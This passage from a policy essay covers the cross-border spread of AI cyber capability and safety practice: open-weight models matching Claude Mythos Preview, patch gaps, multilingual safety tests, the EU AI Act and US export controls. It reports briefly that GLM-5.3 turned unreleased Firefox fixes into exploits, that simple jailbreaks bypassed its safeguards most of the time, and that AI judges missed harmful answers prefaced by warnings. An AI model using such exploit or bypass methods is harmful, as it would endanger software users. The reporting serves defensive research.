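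- *Avoid* measures make the harmful use less likely. The police might catch more gangs, or a law might forbid hospitals to pay ransoms.
- *Defend* measures stop an attempt from succeeding. The hospital might fix the flaws in its software and require a second form of identification at login.
- *Remedy* measures limit the damage from a successful attack. With offline backups and practised paper procedures, the hospital could keep treating patients.

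Most of these need no advanced AI, which matters for countries that can't get the newest models. Toner makes a similar point about biological weapons, where useful preparations include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building the capacity to make vaccines quickly.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. Toner is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that kind of danger.

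### When did the hacking ability of Mythos Preview become downloadable?

In April 2026 Anthropic set out to create an adaptation buffer through Project Glasswing, which gave defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. It did this because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The project's founding partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software.

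We can estimate when this head start should have ended by adding the open-weight lag to the announcement date, 7 April. Epoch AI's figure from October, given in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, implies that a downloadable equivalent would appear between 7 October and 7 November. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, which implies a wider window, from 7 August to 7 November.

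The first serious candidate came early in that window, on 14 August, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Z.ai warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got the model first. Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. A month later, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. If they are right, the buffer lasted just under five months from the announcement of Mythos Preview, or about six from the day Anthropic's staff began using it internally.

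GLM-5.3 may not be quite as capable as Mythos Preview. A lag of 6 to 7 months would put it level with the closed models of January and February, which came out before Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in describing a free Chinese rival as dangerous.

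There is less doubt about Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's newer model from June, on three new simulated networks. The buffer for Mythos Preview's abilities therefore ended between late August and November, after roughly five to seven months.

The estimates did well, although Epoch's is a weak test because it was calculated from GLM-5.3. AISI's is a better test because it predates both models. AISI had warned that its figure might not hold for Mythos Preview, which was one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had measured. Chinese developers matched that jump about as quickly as they had matched smaller ones, but a single case can't show that they always will.

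### Finding flaws was faster than fixing them

Project Glasswing's defenders found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Progress was far slower in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human experts checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62% as real and serious, which suggests that nearly 3,900 of the flagged flaws are. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

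To fix all 3,900 by the time Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, the maintainers would have had to fix about 39 a day from then on. They had fixed fewer than two a day since Project Glasswing launched. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, and it probably missed some that maintainers hadn't announced, so the final total must have been much higher than this pace implies. Even so, a twentyfold acceleration seems unlikely.

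Companies can fix flaws faster when they own the code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed over 2,100 flaws with a publicly available model. The volunteers had to wait for somebody to verify and report each flaw before writing a fix in their spare time.

A published fix protects users only once they install it. Until then, attackers can study the changed code to find the flaw in the old version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this *patch gap*. They gave the model fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and asked it to build a web page that could steal a file from anyone who visited it with the current Firefox.

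The model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them. They also spent more than that building and testing the Firefox set-up, so an attacker starting from nothing would pay far more than $1,000 for the first success.

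Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until release, and release them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but even that is slow compared with an attack that takes two days to build.

### The November outages

Rushed fixes can cause damage. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email service and the National Security Agency's classified network failed, aviation authorities grounded flights across the United States, and Apple, Chase and United Airlines had problems. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Vulnageddon' Arrives*, writes that every affected organisation denied that hackers were responsible, and that most blamed an upgrade or fix that went wrong.

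US officials linked some of the disruption to patching, the installation of security fixes. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was at times causing "short-term disruption", according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. The director of national intelligence blamed patching for the NSA outage, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. None of these officials said that patching had caused all the outages, and the government said it had no evidence that the outages were connected.

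Security fixes therefore have a lag similar to the drug lag. A hospital that waits a week before installing a fix can first see whether it crashes other people's computers. But unlike a short delay in medicine, which seldom gives anyone a new way to harm the patient, this wait can give attackers time to exploit the fix. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to turn a published fix into an attack, so during that week the hospital could be exposed to anyone who had done the same.

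### Did the buffer make a difference?

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) doubts that the danger was ever as great as Anthropic and others suggested. A few weeks after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert had argued that the model had reached the level of Mythos Preview without much visible harm, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. "Black October" followed, a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, along with reports of more hacks and overstretched emergency responders. Lambert largely stands by the argument, but now expects an expensive and turbulent period and is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

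The absence of a catastrophe after August is good evidence against the most extreme warnings. It is weaker evidence that an open release in April would have been harmless, because by August defenders had been fixing flaws for almost five months. Public data can't yet show whether the buffer worked or was never badly needed. Attacks can also stay hidden for months, as the damage from the drug practolol did for years, so the apparent calm in September is weak evidence about what attackers did that month.

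A better test would compare software that Project Glasswing covered with similar software it didn't. If the buffer helped, attackers should have exploited fewer flaws in the first group after August. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Who gets the extra time?

The length of the buffer varies between defenders. Anthropic's staff had the model about six months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Project Glasswing's founding partners had it for a little under five. Everyone who had to wait for an open-weight model got it on the same day as the attackers.

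Nearly all the founding partners were American. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. But even ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had to wait until after GLM-5.3's release for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledges that millions of organisations and developers are vulnerable to cyberattacks. No vetting process could reach them all in five months.

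Z.ai used this as an argument for open release. The company said that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have access to advanced defensive tools, and that a few makers of closed models shouldn't control them, Baptista and Chen report. Open release would get the tool to a hospital in country B sooner, but attackers would get it at the same moment. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Fasano and colleagues' tests, so the safeguards would do little to stop attackers from using it.

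The best defence of restricted access is that most organisations don't need the tool themselves. They run the same operating systems, browsers and code libraries as everyone else, so when Microsoft or a volunteer fixes a flaw, users in every country can install the fix. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers fixed it, and a clinic in Lagos can benefit even if it has no connection to Project Glasswing.

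Fixes made abroad do seem to protect software that updates itself, such as a browser. They are less likely to reach a wolfSSL device whose manufacturer has gone out of business, or a hospital scanner that staff can't update without recertifying it. They don't help with software that a local contractor wrote for one ministry, because no partner abroad will look at that code. Countries with older equipment and more custom software will therefore get less protection from the same fixes, and published fixes can add to their risk by showing attackers where the flaws are.

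Such countries could still have used the months after April. Many publicly available models could already find large numbers of flaws, even if they missed the most sophisticated ones. Anthropic's advice to network defenders was mostly familiar: install updates quickly, require a second form of identification and keep detailed logs. A hospital can do all of this without access to Mythos, but it needs staff with the time and training, and such staff are often scarcest in the places that adopt technology last.

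## Do safety practices travel with the technology?

Some safety practices travel with the technology. When the hospital in country B switches on its diagnostic model, it also gets the protections that the developer built in. For example, the model may refuse to help someone plan a poisoning. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also watch for misuse and close accounts from the first day.

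The hospital also needs safeguards that no developer can supply. Its doctors have to know when to distrust the model, somebody has to collect reports of missed tumours, an inspector has to understand the test results, and a court has to decide who is liable for mistakes. Country B must develop these safeguards itself, and buying the model doesn't ensure that they will be ready by month 30. Local safety practice therefore has its own lag, which can be much longer than the adoption lag.

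### Do built-in protections work in every language?

Developers do most of their safety training in English. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tests for advanced cyber skills and for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons are especially concentrated in English.

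The broadest official tests come from the network of AI safety institutes, set up in 2024 and since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in which every member except the United States took part. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Human reviewers counted an answer as acceptable if it was relevant and didn't enable harm.

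On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time and the other 74%. The institutes don't reveal which was which. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of those in English. The gaps were larger for attempts to trick the model, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Japan and South Korea are rich countries with their own AI industries, so weak protection affects rich countries too. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages.

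These results are only indicative because they come from single runs of two older models, with few reviewers per language. A newer study shows that English isn't always the safest language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five families in ten languages, running each prompt ten times. Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English, including every version of xAI's Grok and of DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22% of the harmful prompts in English and 12% in Bengali. Failure to understand the question explained very little of this. OpenAI's models followed the expected pattern more closely and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

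Across the configurations, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 2% to 28%. A country choosing a model should therefore care at least as much about the model as about the language its people speak. DeepSeek's rate of about 3% was among the lowest, so a Chinese model need not have weaker refusals than an American one, at least against this fixed set of prompts.

Even a small model can be clearly less safe in other languages than in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is light enough to run on modest hardware. The model gave unsafe answers to none of 75 English prompts, but to 35 of 375 prompts (9%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A clinic with little money might well choose a model of this size. The study relied on machine translation and an automated judge, so the exact rate is uncertain.

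AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions, did worse in a later test by the network. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of 46% for one model and 23% for another on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Across both models, the pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, than in other languages, but only one model showed this pattern. An agent could also fail by botching a harmless task, as happened in about 30% of such tasks in English, so the pass rates measure competence as well as safety.

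Better tests would need people who know both the language and the danger being tested, such as a biologist who speaks Yoruba for a biosecurity test in Yoruba. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found that safety data written or checked by native speakers is disproportionately missing for languages with few digital resources. It warns that a developer can truthfully say it has evaluated a model in such a language even if the test was much less rigorous than the English one.

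### When the model leaves the developer's servers

If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's trained refusals are included in the parameters, although anyone who controls the machines can change the model. The developer's monitoring doesn't cover the hospital's copy. The developer can publish a better version, but it can't make the hospital install it.

A cloud company that hosts the model may do some of this monitoring. Otherwise the hospital has to do it, and can download software to help. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* used Llama Guard, an open-weight model that labels answers as safe or unsafe. Somebody at the hospital still has to install the filter, read its alerts and decide what to do about them.

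The filter may also work less well in the local language. In the network's test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2, an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 19% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Often the answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted it. In tests of agents, the two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15–41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and the AI judges were usually more lenient. A hospital that relied only on such a judge would miss some problems that a human reviewer would catch.

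Poorer countries that choose open-weight models to save money therefore take on the most monitoring work with the fewest people to do it.

### How developers copy one another's precautions

Safety norms can spread quickly among developers, at least in their published policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, naming dangerous abilities it would test for and the safeguards it would add if a model had them. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. At a summit in Seoul that same month, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish such frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated them in 2025.

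A company can copy a public safety framework with little effort, and doing so gives it an answer when a government or a large customer asks about safety. Researchers who change jobs take their testing methods with them. Summits and industry bodies put pressure on companies that have made no safety commitments. But most of these measures are voluntary, so a company can adopt a framework without doing the same work to support it.

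The main difference between the United States and China is in who requires testing and what the tests look for.

| | Leading American developers | Leading Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | In frameworks published by individual companies | Most fully in a framework from a research laboratory |
| Shared commitments | Seoul, 2024 | Seoul (a few companies) and a Chinese industry pledge, 2024 |
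| Official testing before release | Voluntary, aimed at dangerous abilities such as hacking | Compulsory for many public services, aimed largely at forbidden content |

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the industry pledge in December 2024, committing to have safety teams and to attack their own models in search of weaknesses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists white papers by Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent on security, privacy and ethics. Of the Chinese documents it lists, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, most resembles the American frameworks. It reached version 2.0 in July 2026. The list is selective and also omits Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, so a Chinese company may have a comparable framework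 that isn't on it.

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3, which resembled Project Glasswing, suggests that actual practice is spreading too. But it gave defenders a head start of only about two weeks, and the model's safeguards were weak, so staged release has spread faster than the protection it is meant to provide.

Some safety knowledge can't be shared freely. The Frontier Model Forum points out that test questions about weapons can contain dangerous details, so export controls may limit who can see them. Each translator or reviewer who handles these questions also increases the risk of a leak. A country could therefore receive a model months before its experts are allowed to see the tests the developer used.

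### Who checks the finished work?

How people use AI also affects its safety. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million conversations with Claude from one week in August 2025. It counted a conversation as automation if the user mainly handed Claude a task to complete, and as augmentation if the user was learning, asking for feedback or working through a task with Claude. Countries that used Claude less per person had more automation.

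One possible reason is that these countries use Claude for different things, especially programming, which people often delegate. To account for this, Appel and colleagues calculated the share of automated conversations expected from each country's mix of tasks. Suppose half of a country's conversations are about coding, which is automated 60% of the time worldwide, and half are tutoring, which is automated 30% of the time. The expected share is 45%, so a country with an actual share of 55% is 10 points above it.

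Countries with higher usage still had less automation after adjustment for their mix of tasks. Each extra point on Anthropic's usage index was associated with about 3 percentage points less automation, so a gap as large as the one between the United States and India would correspond to about 10 percentage points less. Usage accounted for roughly two-fifths of the variation in automation between countries that the mix of tasks did not explain.

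This is only a weak warning sign about oversight, because the data don't show what users do after the conversation ends. A programmer in Lagos may hand over a whole task and then test the code for an hour, while a manager in Sydney may exchange ten messages with Claude and check nothing. The early users in a low-use country may also be unusually skilled, and Appel and colleagues suggest that early adopters everywhere may prefer to delegate.

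The finding also doesn't show that countries become more hands-on as they gain experience. Worldwide, the share of conversations in which users simply handed over a task rose from 27% in late 2024 and early 2025 to 39% in August 2025, while use was growing. Better models make delegation more attractive to everyone. Researchers could measure oversight more directly by deliberately placing errors in an AI's work and comparing how often people in different countries catch them.

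### Which countries are ready to govern frontier AI?

The World Internet Conference, a China-based international organisation, tried to measure the local side of safety in its November 2026 report, whose research leads came from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Cambridge. It covers 24 countries and six dimensions:

- laws, regulators and the resources to run them
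- the expertise to test AI systems and control dangerous abilities
- checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments
- spotting risks early and dealing with incidents
- clear responsibility for AI agents, open models and supply chains
- cooperation with other countries, training and public education.

The researchers broke these down into 22 indicators and then into 130 yes-or-no questions, which they answered from public documents. For each indicator, they put each country in one of five tiers, from S at the top through A, B and C to D. On laws and policies, for example, a country with a binding AI rule reaches at least tier B, but needs evidence of an investigation or penalty to reach tier A. The report treats S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". It gives no overall scores and doesn't rank countries.

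High-income countries were more ready overall. Upper-middle-income countries and the combined lower-middle- and low-income group were about equally ready, and both were substantially behind. The combined group consists of only Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so its result is very weak evidence about poor countries in general.

The weakness among rich countries is more surprising. About two-thirds of the 24 countries had stable arrangements for writing and updating standards, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for controlling how AI systems are deployed. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, so even if all six or so with stable incident reporting are among them, about seven rich countries lack it. A latecomer that wants to copy a mature incident-reporting system for AI therefore has few to choose from.

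The method probably favours governments that publish a lot. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched. They also left out general cybersecurity and data-protection rules that don't mention AI. Country B might have excellent hospital inspectors and honest courts but get no credit for either without a document about AI. A country can also score well on rules that its inspectors don't have the skills to enforce.

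### Did latecomers to the car repeat early mistakes?

Cars are a useful comparison because their safety also depends on built-in protection and local practice. An imported car comes with brakes and seat belts, but the importing country has to supply driving tests, traffic police, pavements and ambulances.

In 1949 the British statistician Reuben Smeed published a formula that fitted road deaths in 20 countries in 1938:

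deaths per vehicle = 0.0003 × (vehicles per person)^(−2/3).

The formula gives about 65 deaths a year per 10,000 vehicles when there is one vehicle for every 100 people, and 14 when there are ten. These rates don't depend on the year. If the formula held everywhere, a country that adopted cars late would at first have the same high death rates as the early adopters did, however good its cars were.

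The United States and South Korea allow a rough test. The figures below come from dividing national counts of road deaths by registered vehicles.

| Country and year | Vehicles per 100 people | Deaths per 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1913 | 1 | 33 |
| United States, 1921 | 10 | 13 |
| South Korea, 1991 | 10 | 32 |
| United States, 2023 | 85 | 1.5 |
| South Korea, 2023 | 50 | 1.0 |

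In 1991, South Korea had about as many vehicles per person as the United States had in 1921. Its vehicles had benefited from 70 more years of engineering, but it had more than twice as many road deaths per vehicle. The Korean vehicle count leaves out most motorcycles, which exaggerates the gap, though probably not enough to explain all of it.

After repeating the mistakes of countries that had adopted cars earlier, South Korea reduced its rate of road deaths much faster than the United States had. It went from 32 deaths per 10,000 vehicles to fewer than two in about 25 years, while the United States took almost 90 years to make a similar improvement. South Korea could borrow seat-belt laws, speed cameras and trauma care that other countries had already tried.

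Many countries haven't reached the second stage. The World Health Organization estimated that in 2016, low-income countries had 1% of the world's vehicles and 13% of its road deaths, while high-income countries had 40% of the vehicles and 7% of the deaths. Low-income countries therefore had about 70 times as many deaths per vehicle as high-income countries, though the true ratio could be anywhere from 50 to 150 because the 1% is rounded. By the same estimates, they had about 80 deaths per 10,000 vehicles, more than the United States had in 1913. Poor roads, crowded vehicles and heavy use of each vehicle all contribute, so these figures don't measure safety practice alone, but they do show that better products can arrive decades before the conditions for using them safely.

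AI has one advantage over cars, because a developer can improve a model's protections after the sale, at least when the model runs on the developer's own servers. A carmaker in 1991 couldn't add airbags overnight to cars it had already sold. But updating the model doesn't improve the hospital's doctors and inspectors. Even 25 years, which was fast for road safety, is a very long time for a technology that changes every few months.

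### Whose norms should everyone follow?

The argument for letting early adopters set the norms is that safety knowledge takes much more work to develop than to copy. South Korea, for example, could adopt the seat belt without having to invent it. Few countries have enough specialists to design tests for AI-assisted hacking, and a small country that required its own version of every test might only lead developers to launch elsewhere first. Common tests also let a regulator in B compare its results with those from A.

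Safety practices may travel poorly because early adopters design them for their own conditions. Seat belts and airbags, for example, protect people inside cars, but more than half of the people who die on the world's roads are walking, cycling or riding motorcycles. A country could therefore copy every rule on protecting car occupants and still not address most of its road deaths.

AI tests have similar gaps. Some test prompts that Vij and colleagues translated kept references to Japanese media figures or English names, which made them odd questions in Telugu or Swahili. In the Cantonese test, reviewers applied Canadian law, under which some prompts meant to show malicious use no longer did so. The same answer can also be more dangerous in one place than in another. The Frontier Model Forum notes that biological advice that seems harmless in a country with strict controls on laboratory materials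 could be of real help to an attacker in a country without them.

Copying the methods while rewriting the content would avoid much of this. The network's test of agents did so on a small scale. All the countries used the same procedure, but Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks of its own, including phishing and impersonation. A laboratory in California might not have thought of these tasks, though ten tasks won't protect Kenyans from fraud.

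It is less clear who would pay for this work in languages that bring developers little revenue. The Frontier Model Forum suggests full testing for some languages, basic testing for others and a minimum level of safety for the rest. Priority would depend partly on the number of speakers, available resources and the presence of likely attackers. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but models could end up least tested in the languages of countries with the fewest inspectors. National institutes could fill part of the gap, but only one of the network's ten members, Kenya, is in Africa.

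## How far can one country's rules reach?

Kenya can write its own tests for AI-assisted fraud, but it can make a developer in California pass them only if it has some leverage over that developer. Governments have the most power over AI that runs on a company's servers, because they can give orders to the company. They have much less power over models that people download and run themselves, since the developer may not know who those people are.

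### What can a government control?

A government may host the developer, control access to a market, control chips and data centres, or require licences for exports. The spread of AI affects each of these differently.

| What the government controls | If more countries build advanced AI | If more countries use AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's home | It governs a smaller share of developers | Its conditions cover more people abroad, as long as they use the developer's servers |
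| Access to a market | It can exclude one seller at less cost to its residents | Its market becomes a smaller part of sellers' income, unless use at home grows as fast |
| Chips and data centres | It keeps its power while new developers need its chips and loses it if they make their own | It has more data centres to watch, and more AI runs on machines too small to watch |
| Exports of models | Customers it refuses can go to another supplier | A refusal does more damage, so the threat is stronger until customers find a substitute |

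The developer's home country has the most control. Its officials can question staff, inspect a model before release or stop a training run. The safety conditions it sets can also protect patients in country B, even if B has no AI law.

Countries without their own AI developers influence foreign ones mostly by controlling access to their markets. Italy got OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month in 2023, but OpenAI might have stayed out of a much smaller market.

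Control of chips can extend far beyond a country's borders. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, but the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or software under its foreign direct product rule. Control of data centres is more local. The host country can inspect or shut down the machines even if the developer and all the users are elsewhere.

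### When do companies follow EU rules outside the EU?

Companies sometimes follow EU rules in countries where the EU has no authority. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the *Brussels effect* in 2012. She argues that it requires a large market, officials who can enforce the rules, political support for strict ones, and a target that can't move away. (Investors can move money abroad to avoid a tax, but a company that wants European customers has to sell in Europe.) It must also be cheaper for the company to make one product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe.

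We can reduce the company's choice to four amounts:

- E, the profit it would make in the EU before the cost of following the rules
- c, the cost of following them there
- d, the cost of keeping a separate version for Europe
- l, what it would lose by following the same rules everywhere else.

The company serves the EU if E is greater than c plus the smaller of d and l. If it does, it follows EU rules worldwide when l is smaller than d.

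Suppose E is €100 million, c is €30 million, d is €50 million and l is €20 million. The company then follows EU rules everywhere. If engineers find a way to run a separate European version for €5 million, it does that instead. If a separate version still costs €50 million and the company can make only €40 million in Europe, it stays out of the European market.

The spread of AI use can weaken the Brussels effect. If the company's business outside Europe tripled, l might rise from €20 million to €60 million while d stayed at €50 million, and a separate version would then be cheaper.

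Apple has applied one EU rule worldwide and another only in the EU. EU law requires new phones to have a USB-C charging port from the end of 2024, and Apple switched iPhones to that port worldwide in September 2023. When the Digital Markets Act required Apple to allow rival app stores, it at first opened the iPhone to them only in the EU. Limiting USB-C to the EU would have meant making two versions of the hardware, but Apple could limit rival app stores to the EU by using software to check where a user lives.

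Most AI products are closer to the app store, in that their behavior can easily differ by country. A chatbot can show a warning label or refuse a request in one country and not in another. Training data is harder to vary, because that would mean training a second model.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied this reasoning to the draft EU AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies follow EU rules abroad, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy those rules. They expected both for parts of the Act. They thought a de facto effect was most likely for large American companies selling systems classed as high-risk, such as some hiring software and medical devices, and less likely for products that companies already adapt to each country, including many systems for governments.

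They also pointed out that the earlier in development a company has to split its product, the more work a separate European version takes. If an EU requirement affects the underlying model, on which the company builds dozens of products, it has to duplicate nearly everything. The company can simply add a European setting at the end if the requirement affects only the finished product.

### The EU AI Act in late 2026

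The Act has a wide reach on paper. Its scope provision, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, covers anyone who places an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI, and foreign providers and users of a system if its output is used in the EU. An Indian company that uses AI to sort job applications for a Paris employer could come under the Act without selling any software in Europe.

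Much of the Act does not apply yet. Its timetable, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, is now as follows:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and enforcement of those already in force |
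| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) | Rules for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws |

The European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of AI in a regulated product. A patient may therefore have to wait until August 2028 for protections originally due in 2027.

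The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real, and argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only given itself more time.

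The postponement also means the predicted Brussels effect for high-risk systems has not had a proper test. Companies have little reason to rebuild hiring software worldwide for rules that start in a year and that the EU has already delayed once.

The rules for general-purpose models provide better evidence. They require developers to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, particularly owners' right to refuse text and data mining. This duty applies wherever the training took place, according to the part of the Act reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 106*. A developer that trains in Japan, where owners cannot refuse, is therefore supposed to respect European refusals if it offers the model in the EU.

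According to Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, the worldwide reach explicitly concerns the copyright policy, not the separate duty to publish a summary of the training data. That reach is also legally uncertain because it rests on a recital, which explains a law's purpose but can't create a duty by itself. If courts accept it, the copyright rule is a good candidate for a Brussels effect, because a developer would have to exclude the works the rule covers from the model it sells everywhere or pay for two training runs.

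In summer 2025 the EU invited developers to sign a code of practice on the Act's duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. None of the best-known Chinese developers was among the first signatories.

A company can sign the code without complying with it, and it is hard to tell how much the code changed what companies did. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had worldwide safety frameworks, and a California law now requires large developers to publish one. When a developer tests one model and sells it everywhere, customers outside Europe benefit from the test, but the developer might have run the same test without EU rules.

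The clearest cases of companies making a separate European version or staying out of Europe are those described earlier, such as Meta's text-only assistant and the licences that excluded people in the EU. Privacy and competition law mattered at least as much as the AI Act in most of these cases. So EU rules change what companies offer in Europe, but there is little evidence so far that the AI Act has changed what they offer elsewhere.

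Other governments have borrowed from the EU's AI Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets special duties for high-impact systems and covers foreign companies whose AI affects South Korean users. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with a similar risk-based structure in December 2024. The EU can influence other countries this way even if no company finds its rules convenient, but a government that copies a European law may also copy its delays.

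### American rules that follow the model

Whether EU law applies to an AI system depends mostly on where somebody sells or uses it. American export law applies based on where the technology came from, and it can still apply after the technology has changed hands several times. The examples below assume a model that needs a licence at every step.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Export | A Californian company sends the model's parameters to a data centre in Ireland |
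| Re-export | The Irish data centre sends them to Brazil |
| In-country transfer | The Irish data centre passes them to another company in Ireland |
| Deemed export | The Californian company gives them to a French engineer in San Francisco |
| Deemed re-export | The Irish data centre gives them to an Indian engineer in Dublin |

The Commerce Department's letter of 30 June 2026, which lifted that month's restrictions on Anthropic's models, named all five kinds of transfer. It ended the licence requirement for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer, including deemed export or deemed reexport" involving Mythos or Fable (quoted in Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). This implies that the department had claimed control over all five. If so, a bank in Dublin could have broken American law by giving an Indian employee access to either model, even if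 the whole exchange took place in Ireland.

Greenberg Traurig warned companies that the restrictions could also cover requests sent by software. For example, a sales program might pass a customer's question to Fable 5 in the background. The employee using the program might not know that it relied on a controlled model, so a company would have to check its software as well as its staff.

A government's best threat against a foreign company that ignores its export rules is to cut off the company's future supplies. For the United States, this works well when the company needs American chips, but poorly when it can buy what it needs from China. American export rules also generally exclude openly published software and technology, so they give Washington a great deal of power over a closed model but very little over an open-weight model once anyone can download it.

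### When there is no provider to order

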